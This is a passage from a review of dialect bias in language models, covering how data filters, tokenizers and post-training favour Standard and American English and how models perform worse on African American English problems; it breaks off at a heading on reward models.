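The school study supports the conclusion that a filter can favour some communities over others even when nearly everyone is trying to write the same variety. Later papers often cite it for a broader claim. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), for example, cites it as evidence that quality filters disproportionately reject nonstandard varieties. The study did not test this, because its regression used location, wealth, education and school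 type but no measure of grammar. Most school newspapers also have a teacher as adviser and aim for standard written English, so they are a poor place to look for habitual "be".

### Filters and self-described authors

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the question from school newspapers to 10.3 million websites that have an "about" page. They used these pages to identify each site's topic and country, whether an individual or an organization ran it, and, for individuals, their occupation. They then ran ten filters on another page from each site and simulated two policies, one that keeps only the top-scoring 10% of pages and one that discards the bottom 10%.

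Topic again strongly influenced the scores. A replica of the GPT-3 filter placed 38% of pages by news correspondents in the top tenth and 33% of pages by home inspectors in the bottom tenth. Across the quality classifiers, pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, but the relationship was weak.

Nearly every filter favoured individuals over organizations, even when the researchers compared sites on the same topic. They had predicted the opposite, since an organization can pay an editor. One set of simple rules removed 28.3% of organizations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Business pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, with fewer common words such as "the" and "that". The filters therefore seem to respond to whether a page contains continuous prose at least as much as to whether that prose was copy-edited.

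The programs that identify English have a different bias, which matters more for speakers outside the United States and Britain. One program, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to discard a page associated with Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. All four programs gave Asian pages lower scores than pages from any other continent, even after the researchers accounted for topic and length. The programs sometimes misclassified English that contained many local names, but other pages did include a second language. Developers usually apply the test to entire documents, so if an Indian blogger writes mostly in English but quotes relatives in Hindi, the whole page could be discarded.

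The true loss is probably larger, because Lucy and colleagues began with pages that another program had already rated more likely English than not, which excluded the lowest-scoring pages. C4's threshold of 0.99 was the strictest of those they listed, while LLaMA's developers used 0.50. *AboutMe* did not measure race, gender or dialect, so its results don't show whether AAE pages are removed more often than others.

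### African American English in twelve corpora

To answer that question, Deas and colleagues ran the tweet-trained classifier on twelve open corpora and counted the documents for which AAE was the most probable label. For the largest corpora, they used samples of 250 gigabytes.

| Corpus | Share of documents labelled AAE |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
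| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The published counts for RedPajama-v2 imply 0.39% instead of 0.18%, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Either way, the share is below 0.5%.

RedPajama-v2 has the highest AAE share and the lightest filtering, since its developers meant it as raw material for others to filter. FineWeb-Edu has the lowest share and some of the strictest filtering. Its developers used Meta's Llama 3 model to rate pages for educational value, then trained a small model to imitate the ratings, as *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) explains. They used the small model to filter FineWeb, which has an AAE share about 30 times as high as FineWeb-Edu's. Comparing these two datasets is the closest thing in the table to a before-and-after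 test of a single quality filter.

The developers of DCLM-Baseline started with pages processed much like RefinedWeb's and added a quality classifier. The dataset's AAE share is about a tenth of RefinedWeb's. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the classifier's examples of good text were popular answers from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum and OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and replies for training assistants. None came from Wikipedia or books. Pages therefore score well if they resemble a chatbot's explanation, so the English of earlier chatbots can influence which text is selected to train later ones.

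These figures are only partial evidence that filters cause the default to SEAE. AAE's share is ten to several hundred times lower in strictly filtered corpora than in lightly filtered ones, a gap that chance or differences between crawls would not easily explain. Filtering makes AAE rarer, but AAE makes up less than 1% of even the lightly filtered web, so SEAE would probably have dominated the corpora anyway.

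Deas and colleagues call AAE underrepresented relative to US demographics. However, population share is a poor benchmark because many African Americans do not speak AAE, and those who do often write in a standard variety. AAE's share of all English written online would be a better benchmark, but nobody has measured it.

### What the classifier counted as AAE

The shares also depend on a classifier trained on tweets, and human checks of its labels were not encouraging. Three native speakers of AAE with training in linguistics or computational linguistics read C4 samples that the classifier had labelled as AAE, looking for any identifiable feature of the variety.

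| Classifier's probability of AAE | Texts in which annotators found AAE features |
|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 23.0% |

In every band, most of the texts had no such features, and the classifier was least accurate where it was most confident. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. A page of links to rap downloads can share a lot of vocabulary with tweets from Black neighbourhoods without containing a single sentence of AAE. The classifier also flagged other varieties, including a passage in Hawaiian Creole.

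About 42% of these pages had AAE features, after weighting by the number of texts in each band. If that rate held for everything the classifier labelled AAE in C4, the true share would be about 0.03% instead of 0.07%. The classifier also misses some AAE. It would probably give a different label to a novel with standard narration and AAE dialogue, and the annotators did not check how often this happened.

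Even the confirmed texts were often poor examples of the variety. Among C4 texts with AAE features, the annotators judged 51% unlikely to have been written by a native speaker, and thought 70% of those were not written by a human. Others were corporate social media posts, such as an advertisement telling readers to "ball out" by clicking a link. About 12% of the pages labelled AAE in C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. A model trained on such pages may learn to associate AAE with advertising and rap, and would see little of how people use it in ordinary conversation.

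The annotators also rated 24.5% of the AAE texts in C4 as reinforcing stereotypes and 28.9% as inappropriate for a model to generate. These ratings are much weaker evidence, because the annotators agreed about stereotypes no more often than they would by chance, and about appropriateness only slightly more often.

### Sixteen filters and two exceptions

Deas and colleagues also tested sixteen filters directly. They took web pages from RedPajama-v2 that the classifier had labelled AAE with a probability of at least 0.8, and an equal number that it had labelled White-aligned with the same confidence. Thirteen of the filters gave the AAE pages lower scores on average, which would make those pages more likely to be removed. The thirteen included filters for language and toxicity as well as quality.

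The choice of pages weakens this evidence of bias against AAE. In C4, the annotators had found AAE features in fewer than a third of texts at that level of confidence. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAE" pages in the test had no AAE features, and a filter that gave low scores to lists of rappers' names would appear to be biased against the dialect. The AAE pages were also about a third shorter on average. Gururangan et al. and Lucy et al. both found that most quality classifiers give longer pages higher scores, so length could account for some of the difference.

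A second experiment used text whose origin was clearer: transcribed conversations, tweets and hip-hop lyrics. Eleven of the sixteen filters scored the conversations highest, and twelve scored tweets above lyrics. This suggests that filters do not always reject AAE, since the conversations contain a lot of AAE grammar. But the experiment compared AAE text only with other AAE text, not with SAE conversations, so it cannot show how much a speaker's grammar lowers the score.

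The evidence on filters modelled on Wikipedia is mixed. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) makes the common argument that such a filter will mainly preserve Standard American English, written in the third person and a neutral tone. The penalty for "I" and "you" in the school newspapers is consistent with the point about the third person. But two of the three filters that did not disfavour the AAE group used Wikipedia as their model of good text.

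These filters may have been responding to the pages' topics. Lucy and colleagues found that classifiers modelled on Wikipedia tend to give high scores to pages about music and bands, which Wikipedia covers extensively. If many of the supposed AAE pages were about hip-hop artists, they could have scored well for the same reason, whatever their grammar. Filtering with Wikipedia may still be harmful in practice. RedPajama's developers selected web pages with a classifier based on Wikipedia's references, and the corpus has the lowest AAE share in the table apart from FineWeb-Edu, though other steps in its construction may be responsible.

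A cleaner test would run each filter on the same passage in AAE and SAE, matched for length, topic and punctuation. Native speakers would need to write or check both versions. Any difference in score would then come from the language variety, and researchers could run the test on any open filter at little cost.

### What filtering does for a model's performance

Developers filter web pages because it usually produces a better model for the same money. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compared models with a billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens in English and 20 other languages. The average benchmark score rose from 0.385 to 0.414 when an educational-quality classifier selected the text. Most of the improvement came from a few tests, and a filter for educational text evidently helps most with questions that resemble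 schoolwork. The score on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 0.388 to 0.487, while the score on HellaSwag, which asks how everyday situations continue, fell slightly from 0.543 to 0.538.

*Repetition over Diversity*, a 2026 study of German, supports strict filtering when text is scarce. It reports that several passes over a small, high-quality selection consistently produced better models than one pass over a larger, less filtered collection. This matters for smaller languages, whose developers might otherwise hesitate to discard text.

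The advantage of filtering may shrink as developers use more computing power. Mohri and colleagues trained models of different sizes on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best when trained on the unfiltered sample, provided that training continued long enough. Larger models even benefited from extra pages whose words the researchers had shuffled. The researchers tested how well each model predicted text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic educational texts, which should have favoured the models trained on filtered data.

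They predict that unfiltered text from the whole of Common Crawl would overtake a RefinedWeb-style selection at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. They put the largest current training runs near 5 × 10^26, so the crossover would require about 2,000 times as much computation. They extrapolated from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool of 240 trillion. For now, a developer who stopped filtering would probably get a weaker model by the usual measures.

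Those measures don't show whether a filter harms speakers of other varieties. As Deas and colleagues point out, the benchmarks that guide developers' choices are unlikely to contain AAE. A developer choosing between two filters would see an improvement on science questions without knowing whether the model had become worse at understanding sentences such as "My manager be changing my shifts".

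## American spelling and vocabulary from training data to output

Editing keeps AAE grammar out of print, but it does not exclude British English, which has its own newspapers, dictionaries and style guides. Comparing British and American English therefore tests the simpler idea that models favour American forms because their training text contains more of them. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) makes this comparison at each stage from training data to finished answers. The "English (US)" in the title is a main English option in the settings of products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

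The researchers compiled 1,813 matched pairs of words, of which 1,538 differ in spelling (color/colour) and 275 are different words for the same thing (elevator/lift). They used British English as the reference but did not treat it as more correct. They chose it because linguists have documented its differences from American English in detail, and because schools, courts and newspapers in India, Nigeria and many other former colonies adopted its conventions.

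### Scoring a passage

A word list misses many differences. Americans say "on the weekend" and "I just ate", while British writers prefer "at the weekend" and "I've just eaten". To include such phrases, Nayeem and Rafiei devised a score called DiAlign. A program takes every run of two to five words in a passage and discards runs that contain a name or consist only of very common words, such as "of the". It then looks up how often each remaining phrase, g, appears in Google's collections of American and British books from 1950 to 2022, and calculates a log ratio:

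LR(g) = log₂ (frequency in American books / frequency in British books)

A positive result indicates American English and a negative one British English. The program skips phrases that are missing from either collection. It gives less weight to phrases with similar frequencies in both by multiplying LR by the difference between the two frequencies divided by their sum. If the phrase contains a word from the list of pairs, it then multiplies the result by 1.5.

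Suppose "at the weekend" appears once per million phrases in American books and eight times in British books, and "took the elevator" appears four times in American books and once in British books. These frequencies are invented. For "at the weekend", the log ratio is log₂(1/8), or −3, and the weight is 7/9, or 0.78, so the phrase adds 2.33 points to the British total. For "took the elevator", the log ratio is 2 and the weight is 3/5, which rises to 0.9 because "elevator" is on the list, so the phrase adds 1.8 points to the American total. If a passage had no other usable phrases, its American share would be 1.8 / (1.8 + 2.33), or 44%, and the program would label it British.

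Passages at 51% and 99% both count as American, so the label hides a lot of variation. A passage can get that label without containing a distinctively American word, because any phrase that is slightly more common in American books adds to the total. The phrases overlap, so a word in the middle of a passage can appear in up to 14 of them, and a single "colour" may decide the label of a short text.

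Nayeem and Rafiei tested the score on 750 passages from HuffPost's US news and 750 from the BBC's coverage of England. It classified 93% of them correctly. The published precision and recall imply that it misclassified about 10% of the BBC passages as American and about 4% of the HuffPost passages as British. These errors favour American English, but in a collection that is really about 73% American they would roughly cancel out, with about 3% of all passages misclassified in each direction. The test may also have been easier than the tasks that followed, because even with names removed, news stories contain phrases like "the county council" that reveal where they took place, while an explanation of how magnets work contains fewer such clues.

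### American forms in the training data

The researchers counted the listed words in six pretraining corpora, sampling the last two in the table below. They also ran DiAlign on 10,000 documents from each corpus.

| Corpus | American share of spellings | American share of vocabulary | Documents labelled American |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | 87% | 75% | 80% |
| Wikipedia | 73% | 61% | 72% |
| C4 | 75% | 67% | 74% |
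| RefinedWeb | 77% | 68% | 74% |
| RedPajama | 76% | 66% | 72% |
| Dolma | 77% | 68% | 75% |

American forms are the majority in every corpus. Wikipedia has the lowest share of American spellings, which fits its acceptance of other national varieties. A quarter of the spellings are British even in C4, which contains almost no African American English.

The word counts ignore context, which causes errors in both directions. British programmers write "program" and some British publishers print "organize", but both spellings count as American. "Lift" counts as British even when an American is writing about lifting weights, and errors like this may partly explain why vocabulary looks less American than spelling.

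C4 and RefinedWeb are already filtered, and the study does not compare them with an unfiltered crawl. It therefore cannot show whether quality filters raise the share of American English or whether the web already had that balance.

Post-training data also leans American. In 21 public datasets of example answers and preference judgments, Nayeem and Rafiei found 28.9 million occurrences of the listed words, of which 76% were American. The median dataset was 82% American. OpenOrca, which supplied over a third of the occurrences, lowered the overall share because it was only 72% American.

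The lowest figure was 65%, for Databricks Dolly, and the highest was 90%, for WizardLM Evol-Instruct. Databricks employees wrote Dolly by hand, while WizardLM's text comes largely from ChatGPT. If chatbots write more American English than people do, developers who train new models on chatbot answers will pass that preference on. But OpenOrca fits this pattern poorly, since its answers also come from OpenAI's models.

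### Tokens, and a British model with an American tokenizer

A *tokenizer* is the program that splits text into tokens. Developers usually build its vocabulary by merging sequences of characters that often occur together in a sample of text, so common words tend to need fewer tokens. The average number of tokens per word is the tokenizer's *fertility*.

With GPT-4's tokenizer, the American spellings on the list took 2.73 tokens on average and the British ones 2.86, a difference of about 5%. Where the two varieties use different words, the British word took 16% more tokens. British vocabulary took 13–19% more tokens in all nine tokenizers that Nayeem and Rafiei tested. British spellings also took more tokens in every tokenizer except that of Velvet, an Italian model, where the difference was not statistically significant.

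Frequency may not explain the whole gap in spelling. British forms such as "colour", "programme" and "travelling" have more letters than their American equivalents, and longer words tend to need more tokens. The practical effect is small, because these words are only a small part of most texts.

A model developed in one country can use a tokenizer from another, as StableLM 2 does. Its developer, Stability AI, is British, but the model split all 3,626 words on the list exactly as GPT-4 did, and the 100,256 tokens that the two vocabularies share have the same ID numbers in both.

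In the *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (2024), Bellagente, Tow and colleagues describe extending a tokenizer published by OpenAI with special tokens for code and a different treatment of digits. They chose this tokenizer because it represented code and languages other than English compactly. In preliminary tests, it made no significant difference to the model's performance in English compared with a smaller tokenizer. Nothing in their account suggests that they considered British spelling. Their decision was reasonable for code, but it also brought in whatever balance of American and British words OpenAI's tokenizer already had.

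The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3.3 has a similar origin and split 99% of the listed words the same way as GPT-4's. But DeepSeek in China, Mistral in France and the developers of Falcon3 in the United Arab Emirates built their own vocabularies, and these also represent American forms more compactly. A tokenizer built from mostly American text will probably have this asymmetry wherever its developers work.

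### Prediction cost before and after post-training

A model's loss on a text is its average penalty per token, calculated as in pretraining. A higher loss means that the model assigns the text's tokens lower probability. Nayeem and Rafiei measured loss on pairs of short sentences, such as "The word is color" and "The word is colour". For the main test, they kept only spelling pairs whose two sentences had the same number of tokens, so that the difference in loss could not come from British words being split into more tokens.

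The study tested ten checkpoints (saved versions of models), one pretrained and one post-trained from each of five model families. All ten assigned the British sentence a lower probability than the American one.

| Model family | Extra cost per token of British spelling, pretrained | Extra cost, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.189 | 0.264 |
| StableLM 2 | 0.210 | 0.400 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.213 | 0.234 |
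| Gemma 3 | 0.226 | 0.340 |
| Falcon3 | 0.303 | 0.420 |

These differences add up over a sentence. StableLM's difference makes the American version of a seven-token sentence about 4 times as probable as the British one before post-training and 16 times as probable afterwards.

The test showed a preference for the American version in every pair, which is more uniform than the training data would suggest. Americans often write "catalogue" and "aesthetic", which the full list counts as British. The researchers limited this test to what they call core-quality pairs, which may have excluded such words. The test also measures preference in sentences that give a model almost no context. The same model might well prefer "colour" halfway through an article that has already used "centre" and "labour".

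The increase after post-training is the study's best evidence that tuning strengthens the American default. StableLM, whose developers published their tuning data, had the largest increase. That data included UltraChat, WizardLM and ShareGPT, which are 84–90% American by Nayeem and Rafiei's count. But post-training often makes a model more confident in its predictions generally, which would widen the gap between two spellings even if the tuning data were balanced. A fair test would tune two copies of one model on the same answers, with one set in American spelling and the other in British.

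### What the models wrote

To measure the output, Nayeem and Rafiei put 600 questions to ten models. Half were real search queries from Natural Questions, which pairs them with answers from Wikipedia. The other half came from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum (ELI5). They removed any question that contained a word on their list, so that the question would not suggest a variety of English. Each model answered every question twice, once when told to write in "English" and once when told to write in "British English (en-GB)". Both times, the model was told to use exactly 50 words.

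| Model | Search queries: English | Search queries: British English | ELI5: English | ELI5: British English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 45% | 77% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76% | 51% | 75% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 42% | 73% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 47% | 69% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 42% | 73% | 40% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 74% | 48% | 72% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69% | 46% | 68% | 38% |
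| StableLM 2 1.6B | 74% | 70% | 73% | 67% |
| Velvet 2B | 73% | 69% | 71% | 68% |
| Falcon3 7B | 74% | 66% | 66% | 63% |

Each percentage is the share of answers that DiAlign labelled American. With 300 questions in each set, chance could move a figure by about five points either way, so most of the differences between models in the default condition could be due to chance. A developer's country seems to make little difference. By default, answers from StableLM, the British model, were labelled American about as often as those from the Chinese and French models.

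A request for British English had a large effect on the seven bigger models, particularly on the conversational questions, but barely changed the three smallest. Small models may be worse at following such instructions. StableLM's answers to the search queries averaged 83 words under the "English" instruction, despite a 50-word limit.

Some of the 45% of GPT-4o's answers to search queries that were labelled American probably did follow the request. The score mislabelled about 10% of real BBC passages, so even perfect British English would probably not reach zero. An answer can also use British spelling throughout and still be labelled American because of its ordinary phrases. The labels do not distinguish such an answer from one that kept "color" and "center", which a user would be much more likely to notice.

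### Whether the output exaggerates the data

DiAlign labelled 66–79% of the models' default answers American, compared with 72–80% of the documents in the six corpora. On this measure, the output roughly matches the training data and does not clearly exaggerate its American majority.

StableLM allows the most direct comparison, because Bellagente and colleagues published its full pretraining mixture. RefinedWeb and C4 made up 41% of it, and about 74% of the documents in each were labelled American. The figures for StableLM's answers were 74% and 73%. These shares are close, but most of the remaining mixture came from sources that the study did not score, including CulturaX, a large web collection.

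The comparison is looser for the other models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published the training data mixtures for GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude, so the six corpora are only proxies. The texts also differ in length and genre. Answers were meant to be 50 words long, while the average Wikipedia article in the study had about 670 tokens and the average BookCorpus "document" had only 17, roughly one sentence. Novels, shopping pages and computer code may contain different proportions of American phrases than short factual explanations do, regardless of who wrote them.

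The model's answers may exaggerate the training data's preference for American spelling more than the score indicates. Nayeem and Rafiei used greedy decoding, so if American spelling is the more probable choice in most contexts, nearly all of the spelling should have been American. Fleisig and colleagues found that ChatGPT almost always reverted to American spelling, even when the user's message had British spelling. DiAlign combines spelling with a large number of ordinary phrases, which could keep the overall figure near 75% even if every answer used "color". Nayeem and Rafiei counted spellings in the training data but did not report a separate count for the answers, so the combined score could be hiding an exaggeration in spelling.

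### Why the stages do not establish a cause

The results from the data, the tokenizers, the model probabilities and the answers all show a bias towards American English, but they are not independent. A tokenizer built from mostly American text will favour American words, and a model trained on such text will assign them higher probabilities, so a single imbalance in the data could produce the other three results.

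The study also did not change one stage while holding the others constant. Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge this and suggest retraining models on rebalanced data, replacing their tokenizers or varying only the post-training. Until someone does this, the contribution of each stage is unknown. The tokenizer is probably the least important, since the models assigned British spellings lower probability even when both sentences had the same number of tokens. The training data is the most plausible main cause, because the models' answers match it so closely and pretraining rewards a model for reproducing the proportions in its corpus.

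### What a fair share would be

Nayeem and Rafiei describe American English as overrepresented. Their statistical test compared the corpora with an even split between American and British forms. That standard of fairness is hard to defend because the United States has about five times as many people as the United Kingdom. If only those two countries counted, a proportional share would be about 83% American, slightly more than DiAlign measured in any of the corpora.

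*DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of English speakers do not use Standard American English (SAE), which would put the American share below 20%. The remaining speakers do not all use British spelling. Canadians write "colour" but usually "organize", and Philippine English follows American spelling. A corpus that represented English speakers proportionally would need many varieties, and a score with only two labels could not measure that balance.

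Population shares may be the wrong target. A student in Lagos who needs British spelling for an exam needs it in every answer she gets, not in a random 80% of them. By that standard, the more serious finding is that many answers were still labelled American after an explicit request for British English, even allowing for errors in the score. Misunderstandings can cause users more trouble than unwanted spelling. In an example from Oh and colleagues, a British shopper asks an assistant to buy red pants, meaning underwear, but the assistant assumes American usage and orders trousers.

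### Results for newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, so the answers in the study come from models that developers have since replaced several times. The newest checkpoints in the study are the two versions of Ministral 3, from December 2025. Both assigned British spelling a lower probability than American spelling, but post-training increased the gap by only 0.021, the smallest increase among the five model families. Ministral 3 is a small model, and the researchers did not test its answers.

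Oh and colleagues tested 17 models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. They used language models and rules checked by native linguists to write the same conversations in nine national varieties of English. Each model then had to identify the variety of a conversation or choose the reply that suited it from several options. The best models were right about 70% of the time. The models tended to mistake other varieties for the two largest standards, labelling Canadian and Philippine English as American, and Irish, Scottish and Indian English as British. Claude Opus 4.1 recognized Canadian conversations 33% of the time and called them American 31% of the time.

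These were multiple-choice tests on synthetic conversations, so they do not show how often the models write American English when they answer freely. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) says that models still produce only standard, US-leaning English, but it cites research from 2024. The multiple-choice results do suggest one obstacle to answering users in their own variety of English, because a model that misidentifies a Canadian as an American has no basis for using Canadian spelling unless the user asks for it.

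## African American English in tokenizers, training and reward models

African American English (AAE) differs from Standard American English in grammar as well as spelling, and models get more answers wrong when a problem is written in AAE. To find the cause, Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, compared how models handle matched texts in the two varieties at each stage, from the tokenizer to the reward models used in post-training. Elle concludes that every stage contributes to the accuracy gap. The gap is well supported, but the evidence for its causes is much weaker.

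### Accuracy on matched problems

The main test, which predates Elle's study, comes from *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 programming, mathematics, logic and planning problems in AAE. The speakers checked each other's versions for naturalness, and people who did not speak AAE checked that the numbers and conditions were unchanged. The resulting benchmark, ReDial, avoids the stilted sentences that automatic conversion often produces.

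In late 2024, 13 models solved an average of 59.7% of the SAE problems and 52.9% of the AAE ones. GPT-4o solved 83.2% in SAE and 71.6% in AAE. About four-fifths of that gap came from 240 planning problems, on which it scored 78.3% in SAE and 31.2% in AAE. The gap was 5 points or less on each of the other three kinds of problem. When Lin and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, its overall gap shrank to about 4 points. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering without being prompted to, scored 89.2% in SAE and 86.6% in AAE.

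Elle rebuilt the benchmark with 1,200 problems, mostly multiple-choice, after removing duplicates and fixing errors. In one such error, a programming question asked for a term in the "newman conway python_function", where the original had "sequence". The table gives results for newer models that reasoned step by step.

| Model | SAE | AAE | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 |
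| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 3 27B | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.9% | 59.7% | 4.2 |

All eight models did worse in AAE. They also did worse when they had to answer without reasoning, by 2.1 to 5.2 points. GPT-5.5 makes few mistakes on these problems, so a gap of 3.1 points raises its error rate by about a third, from 8.9% to 12.0%. The changes to the benchmark rule out an exact comparison with 2024, but GPT-5.5's gap is no smaller than o1's was.

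Unfamiliar spelling does not seem to be the main reason accuracy falls on AAE. When Elle corrupted the SAE problems by swapping, deleting or capitalizing characters at random, accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points, compared with 3.1 for AAE. Lin and colleagues added typos to SAE problems until the text was as hard to predict as the AAE versions, and the larger models still did better on the SAE problems with typos. Some errors came from phrasing. For example, GPT-4o took "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general statement and missed the instruction to give the function that name.

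Lin and colleagues also converted the SAE problems by rule, inserting features of AAE grammar. Accuracy fell as they added more features, but never as far as it did with the AAE speakers' own versions. Automatic conversion may therefore understate the difficulty, since it leaves out idioms and ways of organizing a request. But human rewriting can also make a problem less precise. In one example Lin and colleagues mention, "encode the answer" became "wrap it up", which would be vaguer in any variety. Having SAE speakers reword the same problems just as freely would be a useful control.

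Memorization could also widen the gap. The SAE problems come from public benchmarks, some online since 2021, so they may be in the models' training data, whereas the AAE versions are newer. Elle replaced function names partly for this reason, but a model could still recognize a question from the rest of its text.

Other studies report lower scores in AAE on different tasks, using text converted by a program. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo's score on social science questions fell from 85.3% in SAE to 71.1% in AAE. A language model produced the AAE versions, and when the researchers converted them back to SAE, 93.7% matched the original meaning. Lost or altered meaning could therefore account for a few points of the drop. The seven models in the study also used shorter words and sentences in their explanations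 when the question was in AAE. This simpler language could be condescending, or it could be a reasonable response to a less formal question.

*Lost in the Request* (2026) found that dialect also lowered the performance of email agents on three benchmarks, even when the agents had retrieved the right messages. The researchers call the test a deliberate worst case because they inserted dialect features wherever the rules allowed, though few people write that way in every sentence.

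### Seven more tokens per hundred words

AAE text might be harder for a model to understand if the tokenizer splits its words into more pieces. Elle compared token counts for tweets in AAE and SAE rewrites of them. Averaged over seven tokenizers, including GPT-5's, the AAE tweets needed 0.07 more tokens per word. Much of this difference probably comes from spelling. For example, a tokenizer may store "building" as one token but split "buildin'" into three.

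Token count is a poor guide to how well a model predicts a variety. Elle also compared stories that a rule-based program converted from SAE into five other varieties. AAE, Appalachian and Chicano English needed more tokens than SAE, while Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer. Yet models found the Indian and Singaporean versions the least predictable of the five. Elle points out that the varieties' order by token count loosely follows the average incomes of the groups in the United States, but with only five varieties this could easily be a coincidence.

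To test the tokenizer's role, Elle fed ReDial to nine models one character at a time, which removes the unequal splitting of words and leaves everything else about the model unchanged. The accuracy gap between SAE and AAE widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant overall change. The way a tokenizer splits a question at test time is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. The test cannot rule out an effect during training, because all nine models were trained on text split by the ordinary tokenizer.

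A simple classifier could also identify from a model's internal activity whether the problem was in SAE or AAE, with at least 99% accuracy for ordinary tokens and at least 86% for single characters. This is not evidence of bias, because a model that answered people in their own variety would also have to recognize that variety.

### Prediction cost

Elle next measured prediction cost, the average penalty per token, on ReDial. The nine models had only been through pretraining and had between 1 and 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training changes). Each of them found AAE harder to predict, by 0.56 nats per token on average. A nat is the unit of the penalty when it uses natural logarithms, so the difference converts into a ratio of probabilities:

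e^0.56 ≈ 1.75

The models therefore made the average AAE token about 1.75 times less probable than the average SAE token. The gap ranged from 0.47 nats (1.6 times) in one model to 0.66 nats (1.9 times) in another. These figures are averages over whole problems, so the gap may be close to zero for a number or technical term and much larger for a construction such as habitual "be".

Pretraining should produce such a gap when AAE is scarce in the corpus, but the gap alone does not show that the model misunderstands AAE. Deleting 15% of the characters from the SAE problems made them even harder to predict than the AAE versions, yet lowered accuracy much less than switching to AAE did. The difficulty of predicting AAE text may contribute to the accuracy gap, but some other property of the text must matter too.

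### Gradients

Elle's most striking result concerns what a model would learn from each version of a problem. When a model trains on a text, the training program calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the penalty on that text. The list of these effects is the *gradient*, and the program uses it to adjust all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty.

Two texts teach a model similar things if their gradients point in similar directions. Elle measured this with a method from *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026), which takes the cosine of the angle between the gradients. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Elle compared the gradient of each SAE problem with those of several other texts.

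| Text compared with an SAE problem | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| A different SAE problem | 0.57 |
| The same problem with 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| The same problem with 5% extra characters | 0.47 |
| The same problem with 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 |
| The same problem in AAE | 0.35 |
| The same problem with random capitals | 0.34 |
| The same problem with alternating capitals | 0.29 |

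The matched AAE version was less similar than an unrelated SAE problem. Elle infers that models find AAE content harder to learn from than unrelated SAE content. The table does not support such a strong conclusion, because every altered version of the same problem also scored below 0.57, even when only one character in twenty was replaced. In these models, a text's wording and appearance evidently affect the gradient more than its meaning does, whether or not the text is in AAE.

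Some of that difference is unavoidable. Pretraining teaches a model to predict exact words, so an AAE text should push it towards AAE forms and an SAE text towards SAE forms. If the two gradients were identical, the model would learn nothing about AAE grammar from the AAE text. The angle between the gradients also shows only that they differ, not which text is harder to learn from.

The unrelated SAE problems are a questionable baseline because they share a variety and many also share the format of a benchmark question. A fairer baseline, which Elle does not report, would pair each SAE problem with a *different* problem in AAE. If those pairs averaged 0.20, for instance, the 0.35 for matched pairs would show that the models did capture the shared meaning.

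The result may also depend on model size. Kazdan and colleagues compared web pages with altered and translated copies and found that gradients in weaker models mostly reflected surface features such as capital letters. In stronger models, the gradients for a page and its translation were consistently more alike than those for two unrelated pages. Elle's largest model for this test had 12 billion parameters, so much larger ones might treat the two versions of a problem as more alike.

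The gradients also explain little of the accuracy gap. The average similarity was 0.348 for problems that a model solved in both varieties and 0.354 for the rest. Elle takes this as evidence that the divergence does not depend on a problem's difficulty, but it also means the divergence hardly predicts whether AAE will make a model fail. Because Elle trained no models, the gradients show how finished models would respond to further training, but not how they came to handle AAE worse.

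### Reward models and the two varieties

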